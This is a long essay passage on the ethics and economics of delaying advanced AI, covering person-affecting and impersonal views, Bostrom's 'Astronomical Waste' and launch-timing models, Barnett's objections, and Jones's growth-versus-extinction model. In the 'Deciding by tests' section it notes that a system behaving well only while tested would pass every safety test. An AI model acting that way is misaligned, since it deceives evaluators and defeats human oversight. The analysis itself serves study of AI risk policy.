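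In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) defended a much wider version of the person-affecting view. He thought we can benefit people by causing them to exist, even though it would not have been worse for them if we hadn't. On this version, extinction withholds a benefit from everyone who would have lived, so the view gives much the same answer about AI as the impersonal view. People who use a person-affecting view to argue for developing AI quickly need a narrower version.

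### When a policy changes who is born

The narrower versions face what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any large policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or so, hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different policy.

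In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a society that uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for a while, but their distant descendants live much worse. Those descendants would not have existed if the society had conserved its resources, and their lives are still worth living, so the policy is not worse for any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a responsible environmental policy very probably brings different, better-off people into existence instead of making anyone better off.

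The same problem arises with AI. Suppose hasty development leaves people in 2150 poor and under constant surveillance, though still glad to be alive. A slower policy would have led to a better world with different people in it. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody in 2150 has grounds for complaint, and most people find that very hard to accept.

Parfit first responded to the non-identity problem by comparing lives without asking whose they are. If the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if they are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. This principle gives the right answer about 2150, but it doesn't cover extinction, which changes how many people live. The non-identity problem is therefore a good reason to reject the rule that every wrong needs a victim, but it doesn't show that failing to create happy people is a loss.

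### Miserable lives and happy lives

Many readers took the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness of the greatest number to mean that we should produce as many happy people as possible. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson replied that the principle only requires that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible. He later summed up his point as making people happy, not making happy people.

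In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson argued that a couple who expect their child to be miserable have a reason not to have it, while a couple who expect a happy child have no reason, for the child's sake, to have it. Philosophers now call this the *asymmetry*. Narveson reasoned that having a miserable child makes someone suffer, whereas not having a happy child deprives no one.

Most people share the intuition that we have a reason not to have a child who would be miserable, but no comparable reason to have one who would be happy. This is hard to justify. If a happy child is never born, nobody exists to miss out, but nobody exists to be relieved if a miserable child is never born either. If a possible child's suffering can be a reason against having it, one would expect its happiness to be a reason in favour.

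Applied strictly, the asymmetry also implies that extinction would be good if some future lives would be miserable, apart from what it did to the people alive at the time. Suppose 100 billion more people would live over the next thousand years, and one in a thousand would have a life so painful that it would be better never to have been born. We would have a reason to prevent those 100 million miserable lives and no reason to want the other 99.9 billion. Few of those who accept the asymmetry go that far. They usually look for a way to let happy lives offset miserable ones without giving us a reason to create happy lives.

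The impersonal view has its own well-known problem, which Parfit named the *Repugnant Conclusion*. If we rank populations by total welfare, then for any population of ten billion very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. But someone can reject that way of ranking populations and still think that a long, good future would be better than none.

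### "Astronomical Waste"

The impersonal view influenced AI safety most through *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper in which Bostrom (2003) asked how many lives we lose for each second that humanity delays settling space. He made two estimates, both limited to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
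| People per star | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People at one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Possible lives lost per second of delay | about 10^29 | over 10^13 |

(10^13 is a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion.)

For the larger estimate, he supposed that an advanced civilisation could build computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations a second. Simulating a human brain would take about 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds. For the more cautious estimate, of biological humans, he assumed that ten billion people could live around an average star.

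Even by that estimate, each second of delay loses over ten trillion possible lives, while about two people die on Earth. The lost lives are those of people who would never be born, so they aren't deaths, but Bostrom argues that anyone who thinks such lives would be good should find the waste enormous. His argument also applies to non-utilitarians who care about some good, such as friendship or achievement, and who don't care less about each person because there are many others or because that person lives later.

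Bostrom argues that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, although the argument so far seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. Extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay would lose only its first few years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, ten million times as much. He concludes that a one-point reduction is worth a delay of more than ten million years, and that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk.

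The size of the future population cancels out of this comparison because a delay and an extinction lose the same kind of future. Only the length of that future matters. If humans never left Earth and lasted another million years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years. Readers who find 10^38 simulated minds absurd can therefore reject that estimate and keep most of the argument.

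Bostrom defines an *existential risk* as one that would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A ban on advanced AI that kept humanity on Earth for good would meet that definition, so the argument doesn't support waiting forever either.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from a delayed expansion into space. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, many later writers usually mean the loss from a failed expansion instead, so the title of his paper has become a slogan for caution.

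### Bostrom's person-affecting version

The paper also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist. Bostrom first supposes that nobody alive today will live to see space settled. Extinction would then take about 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. He thinks this loss would be terrible but of the same general order as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

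He then allows for at least a 1% chance that medicine will keep some people alive until then. They might live for billions of years in far better conditions, so even that chance could be worth more to them than the rest of their natural lives. Because they have to survive until the technology arrives, Bostrom thinks a person-affecting utilitarian should put more emphasis on speed and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He built his 2026 models around the same balance.

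The weak step in the argument is the value it places on those extra years. If the ten-thousandth year of a life is worth much less to someone than the fiftieth, a small chance of a billion years may not be worth much. Bostrom acknowledges that Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than people with far less money, though he thinks advanced technology might give people new ways to turn wealth into well-being. So person-affecting arguments can also depend on astronomical numbers, which in their case favour developing AI faster.

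### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

Barnett, who wants AI to arrive sooner, doesn't think *Astronomical Waste* supports a delay. His main objection is that AI systems that killed everyone could still found a civilisation and spread through space themselves, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave nobody to settle the galaxy. He agrees that replacement by AI would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he thinks the astronomical future would still happen.

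Barnett suspects that people who disagree are attached to the human species for its own sake. Utilitarians have traditionally cared about every being that can feel, whatever its species. He also points out that everyone alive today will eventually die anyway, and the people who replace them will care about other things.

Critics reply that the successors might not be conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry is confused because he sees no reason why only biological brains could have experiences that matter. Many philosophers agree with him that consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But that implies only that some AI systems could be conscious. An AI might plan, build and conquer through processes unlike those that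 produce human experience, and nobody knows how to check whether such an AI is conscious.

They also doubt that the successors would have values worth continuing. Children inherit much of their parents' biology and culture, so each generation shares most of its values with the next. Barnett answers that AI systems won't have arbitrary values either, since people train them on human writing and try to shape their behaviour. That is a fair point about AI in general, but the successors here would be systems that killed everyone. Their training would have failed in at least one important respect, so they would not be representative of what human training produces. They might still lead rich and happy lives, but it would be strange to count on it.

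Barnett tests people's attachment to the human species with a thought experiment. In one scenario, everyone alive today enjoys a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the utopia, and he's probably right. But that preference shows only that they care more about a century of their own happiness than about which species comes next. Since both scenarios include successors, the choice doesn't show how bad people would find a future with nobody in it.

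He has to establish a great deal for his objection to succeed. If humanity's future would last a billion years and an AI civilisation's future would be worth 90% as much, then reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point would be worth a delay of a million years instead of ten million. Even if the AI future were worth 99.9999% as much, the same reduction would be worth a ten-year delay.

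Barnett says we have too little evidence to call an AI civilisation better or worse than a human one, so we should suspend judgement. But that is different from believing that the two would be worth the same on average. If an AI civilisation might be worth more, someone who multiplies values by probabilities could even favour replacing humans with AI, which Barnett himself regards as a disaster. His argument works best for people who refuse to act on an astronomical difference in value when they can't tell which civilisation would be better. They would have to decide by what happens to people alive today.

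### Can anyone predict effects over a billion years?

Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over such long periods. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do in 20 or 30 years, even though they have plenty of data. No one would accept a ruinous war because somebody had calculated that its benefits would outweigh its harms over the next billion years. He therefore judges AI policy by its effects on people in the coming decades, as we judge almost everything else.

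Extinction seems to be an exception because it is permanent, while the effects of a housing law fade or get lost among other causes. We can't forecast what people will be doing in a million years, but we can be fairly sure that if everyone dies this century, no one will be alive then.

Barnett points out that delay helps the far future only if it makes a lasting difference to humanity's chances. If a ten-year pause only moves the same risk from 2030 to 2040, future people gain nothing from it.

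Later dangers weaken the long-term argument further, as the philosopher David Thorstad has emphasised. Suppose humanity survives the arrival of AI but then faces a 1% risk of extinction from other causes in every century. On average it would last about 10,000 more years, so one percentage point of safety now would be worth a delay of about 100 years. If the later risk is 10% a century, the delay falls to about ten years. Bostrom's figure of ten million years requires humanity to be almost perfectly safe once the danger from AI has passed. That adds another forecast to the argument, a bold one but not absurd, because an AI that shared our goals might protect us from wars and pandemics, as Bostrom suggests.

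Barnett's own case depends on a forecast of rapid medical advances, so the objection that the future is hard to predict counts against him too. It counts more heavily against longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, since he can reasonably say that decades are easier to predict than a billion years.

### "People alive today" is a changing group

About 130 million children are born each year. At the end of a ten-year delay, roughly one in seven people alive would have been born since it began, and after 40 years about half. Someone who decides today and counts only people alive today gives no weight to the deaths of these people if AI then kills everyone, though the same rule applied at the end of the delay would count them fully.

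It seems arbitrary to ignore a child because we are making the decision a year before their birth rather than a year after. Counting such children would generally favour caution, since they are young enough to wait for AI's benefits and would lose nearly their whole lives if AI caused extinction.

Because the group keeps changing, the delay could also become endless. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are never very old or very sick, so waiting a few decades is in their interest. When those decades are over, new people have replaced them and have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but it could happen if one country or an international body controlled the timing.

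Critics of his 2026 paper apply the same reasoning to earlier generations. If people in 1800 had cared only about themselves, they would have been rational to risk humanity's survival for even a slim chance of living for centuries. We were their future people, and most of us are glad that they had no such choice.

Even people who give no weight to possible lives may care about the future, because people alive today care about it. Bostrom considers a family in which an old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson might want an earlier one for hers. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That is plausible among living relatives, but many people also hope for grandchildren who haven't been born yet, and those grandchildren can't want an earlier launch in return. A person-affecting view that gives weight to people's hopes as well as their years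 of life would therefore give some reason to protect future generations.

Barnett doubts that those hopes are strong, because birth rates are falling around the world and voters mostly care about the near future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States about a comparison from Parfit. He thought that the difference between a war that kills almost everyone and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that leaves a few survivors. Most participants disagreed with him when simply asked. Many more agreed when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and most agreed when told that the survivors' descendants would go on to have a very good future.

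That makes the results hard for either side to use. People don't seem to think much about the far future unless somebody raises it, but many care once they think about it. Falling birth rates are weak evidence that people don't care about future generations, since a couple who don't want children may still be horrified by the idea of nobody having any. Governments plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries, though they spend far more on the people who can vote for them.

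### Acting without knowing which view is right

If someone who is unsure acts only on the view that seems more likely, a slight change of mind can reverse the whole policy. A person who was 51% confident in the person-affecting view, for example, would have to ignore future people completely.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend a method more like the one we use for other risks. For each view, we multiply how much better one option is by the probability that the view is right. In the world of 100 people, building now is better by 4.5 lives on the person-affecting view, and waiting is better by 45.5 lives on the impersonal view. Waiting is therefore the better choice for anyone who gives the impersonal view more than a 9% chance of being right.

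With a million future people instead of 1,000, a chance of about one in 11,000 that the impersonal view is true would be enough. With Bostrom's more cautious figure of 10^23 people, scaled down to match a world of 100, a chance of less than one in ten trillion would be enough. The impersonal view then determines the choice for anyone who isn't practically certain that it's false, merely because it counts more lives.

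This should make us suspicious of the method, because we would always end up following whichever theory involved the largest numbers, however unlikely it was. Barnett rejects any morality on which the billions of people alive today barely matter, and says he would do so even if he thought AI more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that one life has the same weight on both views, which we can't establish from either view. We could instead rescale the views so that the stakes of the choice are equal on each. With only two options, we would then follow the more probable view, as under the simple rule.

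Some philosophers prefer to imagine a *moral parliament*, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates bargain. Delegates for people alive today would refuse a ten-year delay that made AI only slightly safer. They might accept a short pause at the most dangerous point, especially in return for more money for medicine. Delegates for future people could agree to that, since they mainly want a lower risk of extinction, and some ways of lowering it take little time.

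Nobody has worked out rules that would let such a parliament produce exact answers. But it is closer than multiplication to how most people think, because they care most about people alive now and somewhat about those who will come later. Someone who cares about both in this way would accept a delay for a smaller gain in safety than people alive today would need for their own sake. They would not accept one for the tiny gains that would be enough under the argument in *Astronomical Waste*.

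## How much extinction risk would a year of delay have to remove?

If only people alive today count, a year of delay saves more lives than it loses when it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.77 percentage points. The *break-even risk reduction* is the fall in risk at which lives saved equal lives lost. About 0.77% of people die each year, so a one-year delay could lose at most that share of today's population. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves 1% of everyone on average, or 82 million of 8.2 billion people.

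The break-even is lower if AI would have prevented only some of the deaths:

| Deaths that a year of earlier AI would prevent | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|
| All 63 million | 0.77 points |
| 30 million, as in the worked example | 0.37 points |
| 5.5 million, with the most pessimistic inputs | 0.07 points |

Counting years of life also lowers the break-even, unless AI extends lives enormously. Suppose AI gave everyone 20 more years. Someone who died during the delay would lose those 20 years, while the average person would lose about 60 years to extinction, the 40 they can already expect plus the 20 from AI. The break-even would then be about 0.26 percentage points, even if AI could have prevented every death during the delay. If people lived for 1,400 years after AI arrived, they would lose about the same number of years either way, and the break-even would go back up to 0.77 points.

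If AI is more dangerous, a year of delay also has to remove slightly less extinction risk to break even, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At an extinction risk of 20%, the break-even reduction falls from 0.77 to 0.62 percentage points.

Many possible delays are far from breaking even. A one-year delay that removed ten percentage points of extinction risk would save 820 million people on average and lose at most 63 million. A ten-year delay that removed one point would save 82 million and could lose about 650 million, leaving out deaths among children born during the delay. A two-year delay, the top of Amodei's range, would have to remove about 1.5 points to break even, which is roughly a seventh of the risk if the risk is 10%.

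### The rates people say they would accept

Barnett argues for accelerating AI, but he said in an online exchange that he would not favour acceleration that dramatically increased existential risk.

A commenter who argued with him would accept a year of delay to remove 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. That threshold accounts for the chance that a war or pandemic during the delay would leave the world worse at governing AI. If deaths from the delay were the only downside, the commenter would accept it for 0.002 points. Among people alive today, that trade would prevent about 160,000 deaths on average and allow up to 63 million. It makes sense only for someone who gives great weight to future people, as this commenter does.

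The two also disagreed about what most people would accept. Barnett guessed a rate nearer 1 percentage point per year than 0.1, because societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. The commenter guessed 0.1, because people mind the death of a child or a young adult much more than a death from old age. About 0.25% of Americans in their thirties die each year, and the commenter set the rate at a bit less than half of that. Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner. These are all guesses about public opinion, and health spending is poor evidence of how people would make a choice they have never faced.

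A society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century, which is one objection to a rate of 1 percentage point per year. But the choice about AI need not recur, because once advanced AI has arrived safely, nobody has to accept more risk to get it sooner.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play are safe, while everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough.

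His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, they have 1,400 years if the launch succeeds and none if it fails. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to 33%. Better lives raise it again. With 20 extra years and life twice as good after the launch, it is 67%.

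The 97% threshold comes from comparing a launch today with never launching, and almost nobody who wants a delay proposes never launching. A risk below 97% can still justify a delay. Launching now at 90% would be foolish if waiting five years would halve the risk.

A commenter pointed out that the model gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone as to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for centuries. Hardly anyone would agree to the second. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. That is a fair defence, but it means the 97% figure isn't enough to decide what anyone should do.

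The threshold also depends on what would happen after a failure. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case an even higher chance of misalignment could be tolerable. Others fear that a failed launch could leave people alive in lasting misery, which would lower the threshold.

### How long to wait

The more useful question is when to launch, given that safety work makes a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom's timing model needs four quantities:

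- m0 is the yearly mortality hazard before superintelligence.
- m1 is the hazard after a successful launch.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If the chance falls by a share g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly fall gives r = 0.105.

A launch after t years then has a failure risk of p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt). A person's expected years of life are

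E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1/m1 years they could then expect to live.

The best launch date is where E stops rising, so we set its derivative to zero. After cancelling the common factors, this leaves

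m0 × (1 − p) = r × p + m1

On the left is the cost of waiting slightly longer: people die at rate m0, and each of them would have benefited if the launch had succeeded. On the right is the gain, which is the fall in risk plus a small term for the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. Solving for p gives the risk at which it is best to launch:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The best wait is the time it takes for the risk to fall from p0 to p*:

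t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the risk is already below p*, it is best to launch at once.

Take an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400. The launch threshold is then 18.6%, and the wait is 0.67 years, or about eight months. This matches the entry in his table of results. (Another entry is wrong. With an initial risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31.4 years, but the table has 14.3.)

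An earlier form of the formula appears in Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder is concerned with humanity's survival, so the danger of waiting is that something else causes extinction first. If that risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI again falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%. Bostrom's threshold is almost 20 times as high, mostly because he counts every ordinary death as a harm of waiting.

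### The model has too many deaths

Bostrom's constant death rate of one in 40 per year implies more than three times the real number of deaths in the first year. At that rate, about 22% of people alive today would die within ten years, while the true share is about 8%. The extra deaths make a short delay look much more harmful than it is.

Setting m0 in Bostrom's formula to the observed death rate of 0.77% lowers the launch threshold from 18.6% to 6.2% and lengthens the best wait from eight months to 11 years. Bostrom doesn't run the model with this rate.

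That slightly overcorrects, because today's population will get older. By 2035 about 74 million people will die each year, perhaps 5 million of them children born after 2025. The other 69 million will be among the roughly 7.55 billion people alive today who are still living then, which gives that group an annual death rate of 0.91%. If the rate rises steadily from 0.77% to 0.91% over the decade, the best wait is 9.6 years.

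In this version of the model, 80% of today's people safely reach the age of superintelligence if it is launched at once, and 86% do if the launch is delayed by 9.6 years, a difference of about 460 million people. A five-year delay already brings the figure to 85%, so someone who doubts the model's later years could stop there and lose little of the benefit. With Bostrom's hazard, a ten-year delay would bring only 72% through.

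### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds considerations that make people more or less patient, starting with a discount rate, which makes a later year of life count for less than an earlier one. Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the gain from a successful launch. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18, so the launch-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 44%.

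Next he supposes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. That favours an earlier launch, because each year of waiting is a year of worse life, even for people who survive the wait. But making life a thousand times better instead of ten times better changes little, because at either level the main concern is how likely people are to live to see it.

He also allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He models this by raising the value of a life, measured in discounted and quality-adjusted years, to the power of 0.74, which is typical of estimates in health economics. Twice as much life is then worth only 1.67 times as much, so people would want at least a 60% chance of winning to accept the gamble.

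The table shows the best length of delay for an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The first column of results is Bostrom's, and the second uses the observed, slowly rising death rate in the same equations. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | With Bostrom's hazard | With the observed death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.6 years |
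| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | Launch at once | 2.2 years |
| Caution about gambles | 1.1 years | 4.5 years |

The observed death rate makes waiting more attractive in every row, but the effect is much smaller when life after the launch is better and people are impatient for it. Under those two assumptions, deaths make up only about a third of the loss from waiting. The rest comes from postponing a better life for people who survive either way. Someone may reasonably want that life sooner, but that is a different argument from the claim that delay causes deaths, and a weaker reason to risk everyone's survival.

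### A pause at the end

So far we have assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks safety work would go fastest just after a company has built a system capable of full AGI (artificial general intelligence) and before it deploys the system widely. Until the system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it does, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and get its help with the research.

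In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists and 25% for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

If AGI is available immediately and safety progress in the slower phase reduces risk by 5% a year, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. These pauses end when safety progress is assumed to slow in the model, so the best stopping point mostly depends on when the easy gains run out. Using the observed death rate leaves the 1.3-year pause for the 20% case unchanged.

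The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. If mortality doubled once AGI existed, perhaps because of new weapons, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine had already cut mortality to the level Bostrom expects after superintelligence, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the development of AGI. If AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and ordinary safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best plan in his model would be to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

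Bostrom's model favors hurrying because people get the better life sooner and he discounts later years. The death toll contributes little to this result, since at the observed death rate about 89% of today's people would live to see safe superintelligence whether developers skipped the five years or used them for safety work. The advice to pause at the end has firmer support because it assumes only that researchers learn most from the finished system.

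In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Both readings have some basis, since the paper's slogan recommends speed now and restraint later, and a company can easily follow the first recommendation without the second.

Even a pause of 1.3 years may be hard to arrange. Bostrom thinks a pause is least risky when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates such leads at a few months. A longer pause would require competitors or governments to agree, and he thinks pauses of that kind are riskier.

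### Deciding by tests

A pause of fixed length can be longer than necessary if the system is safe, or too short if it is dangerous. Bostrom therefore also models a decision-maker who doesn't know the risk and learns about it from tests. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk.

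A system with a 20% risk would pass such a test 80% of the time, and one with an 80% risk would pass 20% of the time. A single pass therefore quadruples the odds that we have the safer system rather than the more dangerous one. A pass is much less useful for distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with either risk would usually pass.

Tests improve the expected result in all eight of his scenarios, by at most 4%. They can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, the average launch comes 1.2 years later than without tests, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, the average launch comes two years earlier because it isn't worth holding back a system that keeps passing, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

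This is a better guide to policy than any single launch date, and it resembles Amodei's plan to link the pace of AI to evidence of safety. But it assumes that dangerous systems fail tests in proportion to how dangerous they are. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass every time, and the decision-maker would become more confident with each pass. The tests also help only if a company is willing to act on a failure.

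### How fast does safety improve?

All these results depend on how quickly safety work lowers the risk. The table shows the best wait for an initial risk of 20%, counting only years of life:

| Yearly fall in risk | With Bostrom's hazard | With the observed death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 5% | Launch at once | 7.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
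| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Waits are longest when progress is moderate. Very slow progress favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves almost nothing, and with very fast progress a short wait is enough. At the observed death rate, any wait is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 2.7% a year. With Bostrom's hazard, the minimum is about 9.2%.

Nobody has measured how much a year of delay would reduce extinction risk. Researchers can count how often a model lies or breaks a rule in an experiment, but they can't convert those counts directly into a probability of extinction. A model that lies half as often as the last one isn't necessarily half as likely to kill everyone, particularly if it is also much more capable. Even the starting risk is a matter of judgement, and the yearly change is harder to estimate. The worked case therefore uses 10% only as an example.

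Barnett doubts that even a long and well-timed delay would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount. He thinks safety comes mostly from deployment, as people use a technology, find out what goes wrong and fix it, so a delay would postpone those lessons along with the benefits. If he is right, five years of delay could lead to over 300 million deaths and prevent far fewer. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, for example, would save about 8 million people on average.

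The commenter who argued with him thinks that a well-timed pause or slowdown of up to five years could at least halve the risk, because far more people would work on safety. Halving the risk over five years means lowering it by about 13% a year. A five-year pause that did this would save more people alive today than would die because of the delay, as long as the initial risk was above about 8%. If the initial risk were 20%, the pause would lower it by ten percentage points, which would save 820 million lives on average, while the delay would cause at most about 325 million deaths.

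Barnett and Bostrom disagree mainly about facts, and people who give no weight to future generations could take either side. Barnett's account fits most technologies well, since engineers usually learn from failures that people survive. It fits less well if the first serious failure could kill everyone, though researchers may still learn a lot from the smaller failures of weaker systems. But they can also learn from a strong system without releasing it, as in Bostrom's final pause, so the need for experience doesn't by itself rule out a delay.

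A pause could also make AI more dangerous, and Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes with little oversight. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. In such cases r would be negative, and people alive today would face both the deaths during the wait and a greater danger at the end of it.

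The number of deaths during a delay can also change. A reader of Bostrom's paper complained that he models safety progress in great detail but treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case. Another commenter suggested spending the AI industry's research money on longevity instead, though a third doubted that humanity is good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Weaker AI might also help. One participant who is very worried about AI would probably support a delay of around ten years before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability, even if each year had to remove 1 percentage point of extinction risk to be worthwhile. During the delay, people would use tightly controlled AI, at or just below the level of top human experts, to work on safety and reduce deaths in the meantime.

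## What do economists' models of growth and extinction risk say?

Most economists' models suggest that higher incomes justify only a small risk of extinction, while much longer lives could justify a large one. The calculations so far have mainly counted lives and years of life. Economists also count consumption, so they can estimate how much extinction risk faster growth would justify and how much to spend on making AI safer. Their estimates of the acceptable risk range from almost none to almost any, depending mainly on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer and on how much AI would lower death rates.

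### How long to run a dangerous AI

The best-known model is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In it, an AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, about five times the usual American growth rate. Each year, it also has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones made up for illustration. A planner acting for everybody decides when to switch it off.

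The planner needs a dollar value for life to compare a risk of death with extra income. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. American agencies use roughly this figure when they write safety rules. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so the figure works out to $250,000 per year of life, about six times what Jones assumes the average American consumes in a year.

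At that price, a 1% chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10%, so the planner should let it run. But richer people put a higher value on staying alive, so the risk becomes harder to justify as consumption grows. The planner should stop when

v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption c, g is the growth rate, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the planner should run the AI until v(c) rises from six to ten. With a 2% risk, the expected loss from extinction would equal 12% of consumption from the start, which is more than the 10% growth, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

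How soon a year of life becomes worth ten years of consumption depends on the *curvature of utility*, which measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

| Curvature | Best time to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
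|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

The same reasoning implies that people in poor countries should accept more risk for growth than people in rich ones, because extra income improves their lives more. But they may get less extra income from AI, since economists expect it to raise growth less in poor countries.

### Why longer lives justify more risk

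Jones then considers a single choice between adopting the AI now, with a one-off risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
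| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At any curvature above 1, income can't raise well-being past a certain ceiling, so people who are already fairly close to it would gain little from even infinite wealth. Extra years of life don't lose value this way, and they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. At a curvature of 2, halving mortality would justify an extinction risk of up to about 26%, even if growth stayed at 2%. With Bostrom's lifespans of 40 years before superintelligence and 1,400 after it, the maximum acceptable risk would rise to about 72%.

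For people in rich countries, then, future abundance is a poor reason to risk extinction. The case for speed has to rely on medicine, so it depends on how much AI would lower death rates and how soon.

These limits are too high to guide decisions about delay, because the planner in the model can't choose to wait. Jones assumes that mortality halves on the day AI arrives and would otherwise never improve. This assumption matters most when he gives the distant future more weight. With that extra weight, the limit at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, but rises to 91% if AI also halves mortality, since every later generation would live longer. But later generations could get those longer lives from a safer AI launched a few decades from now. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that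 his calculation applies only from then on.

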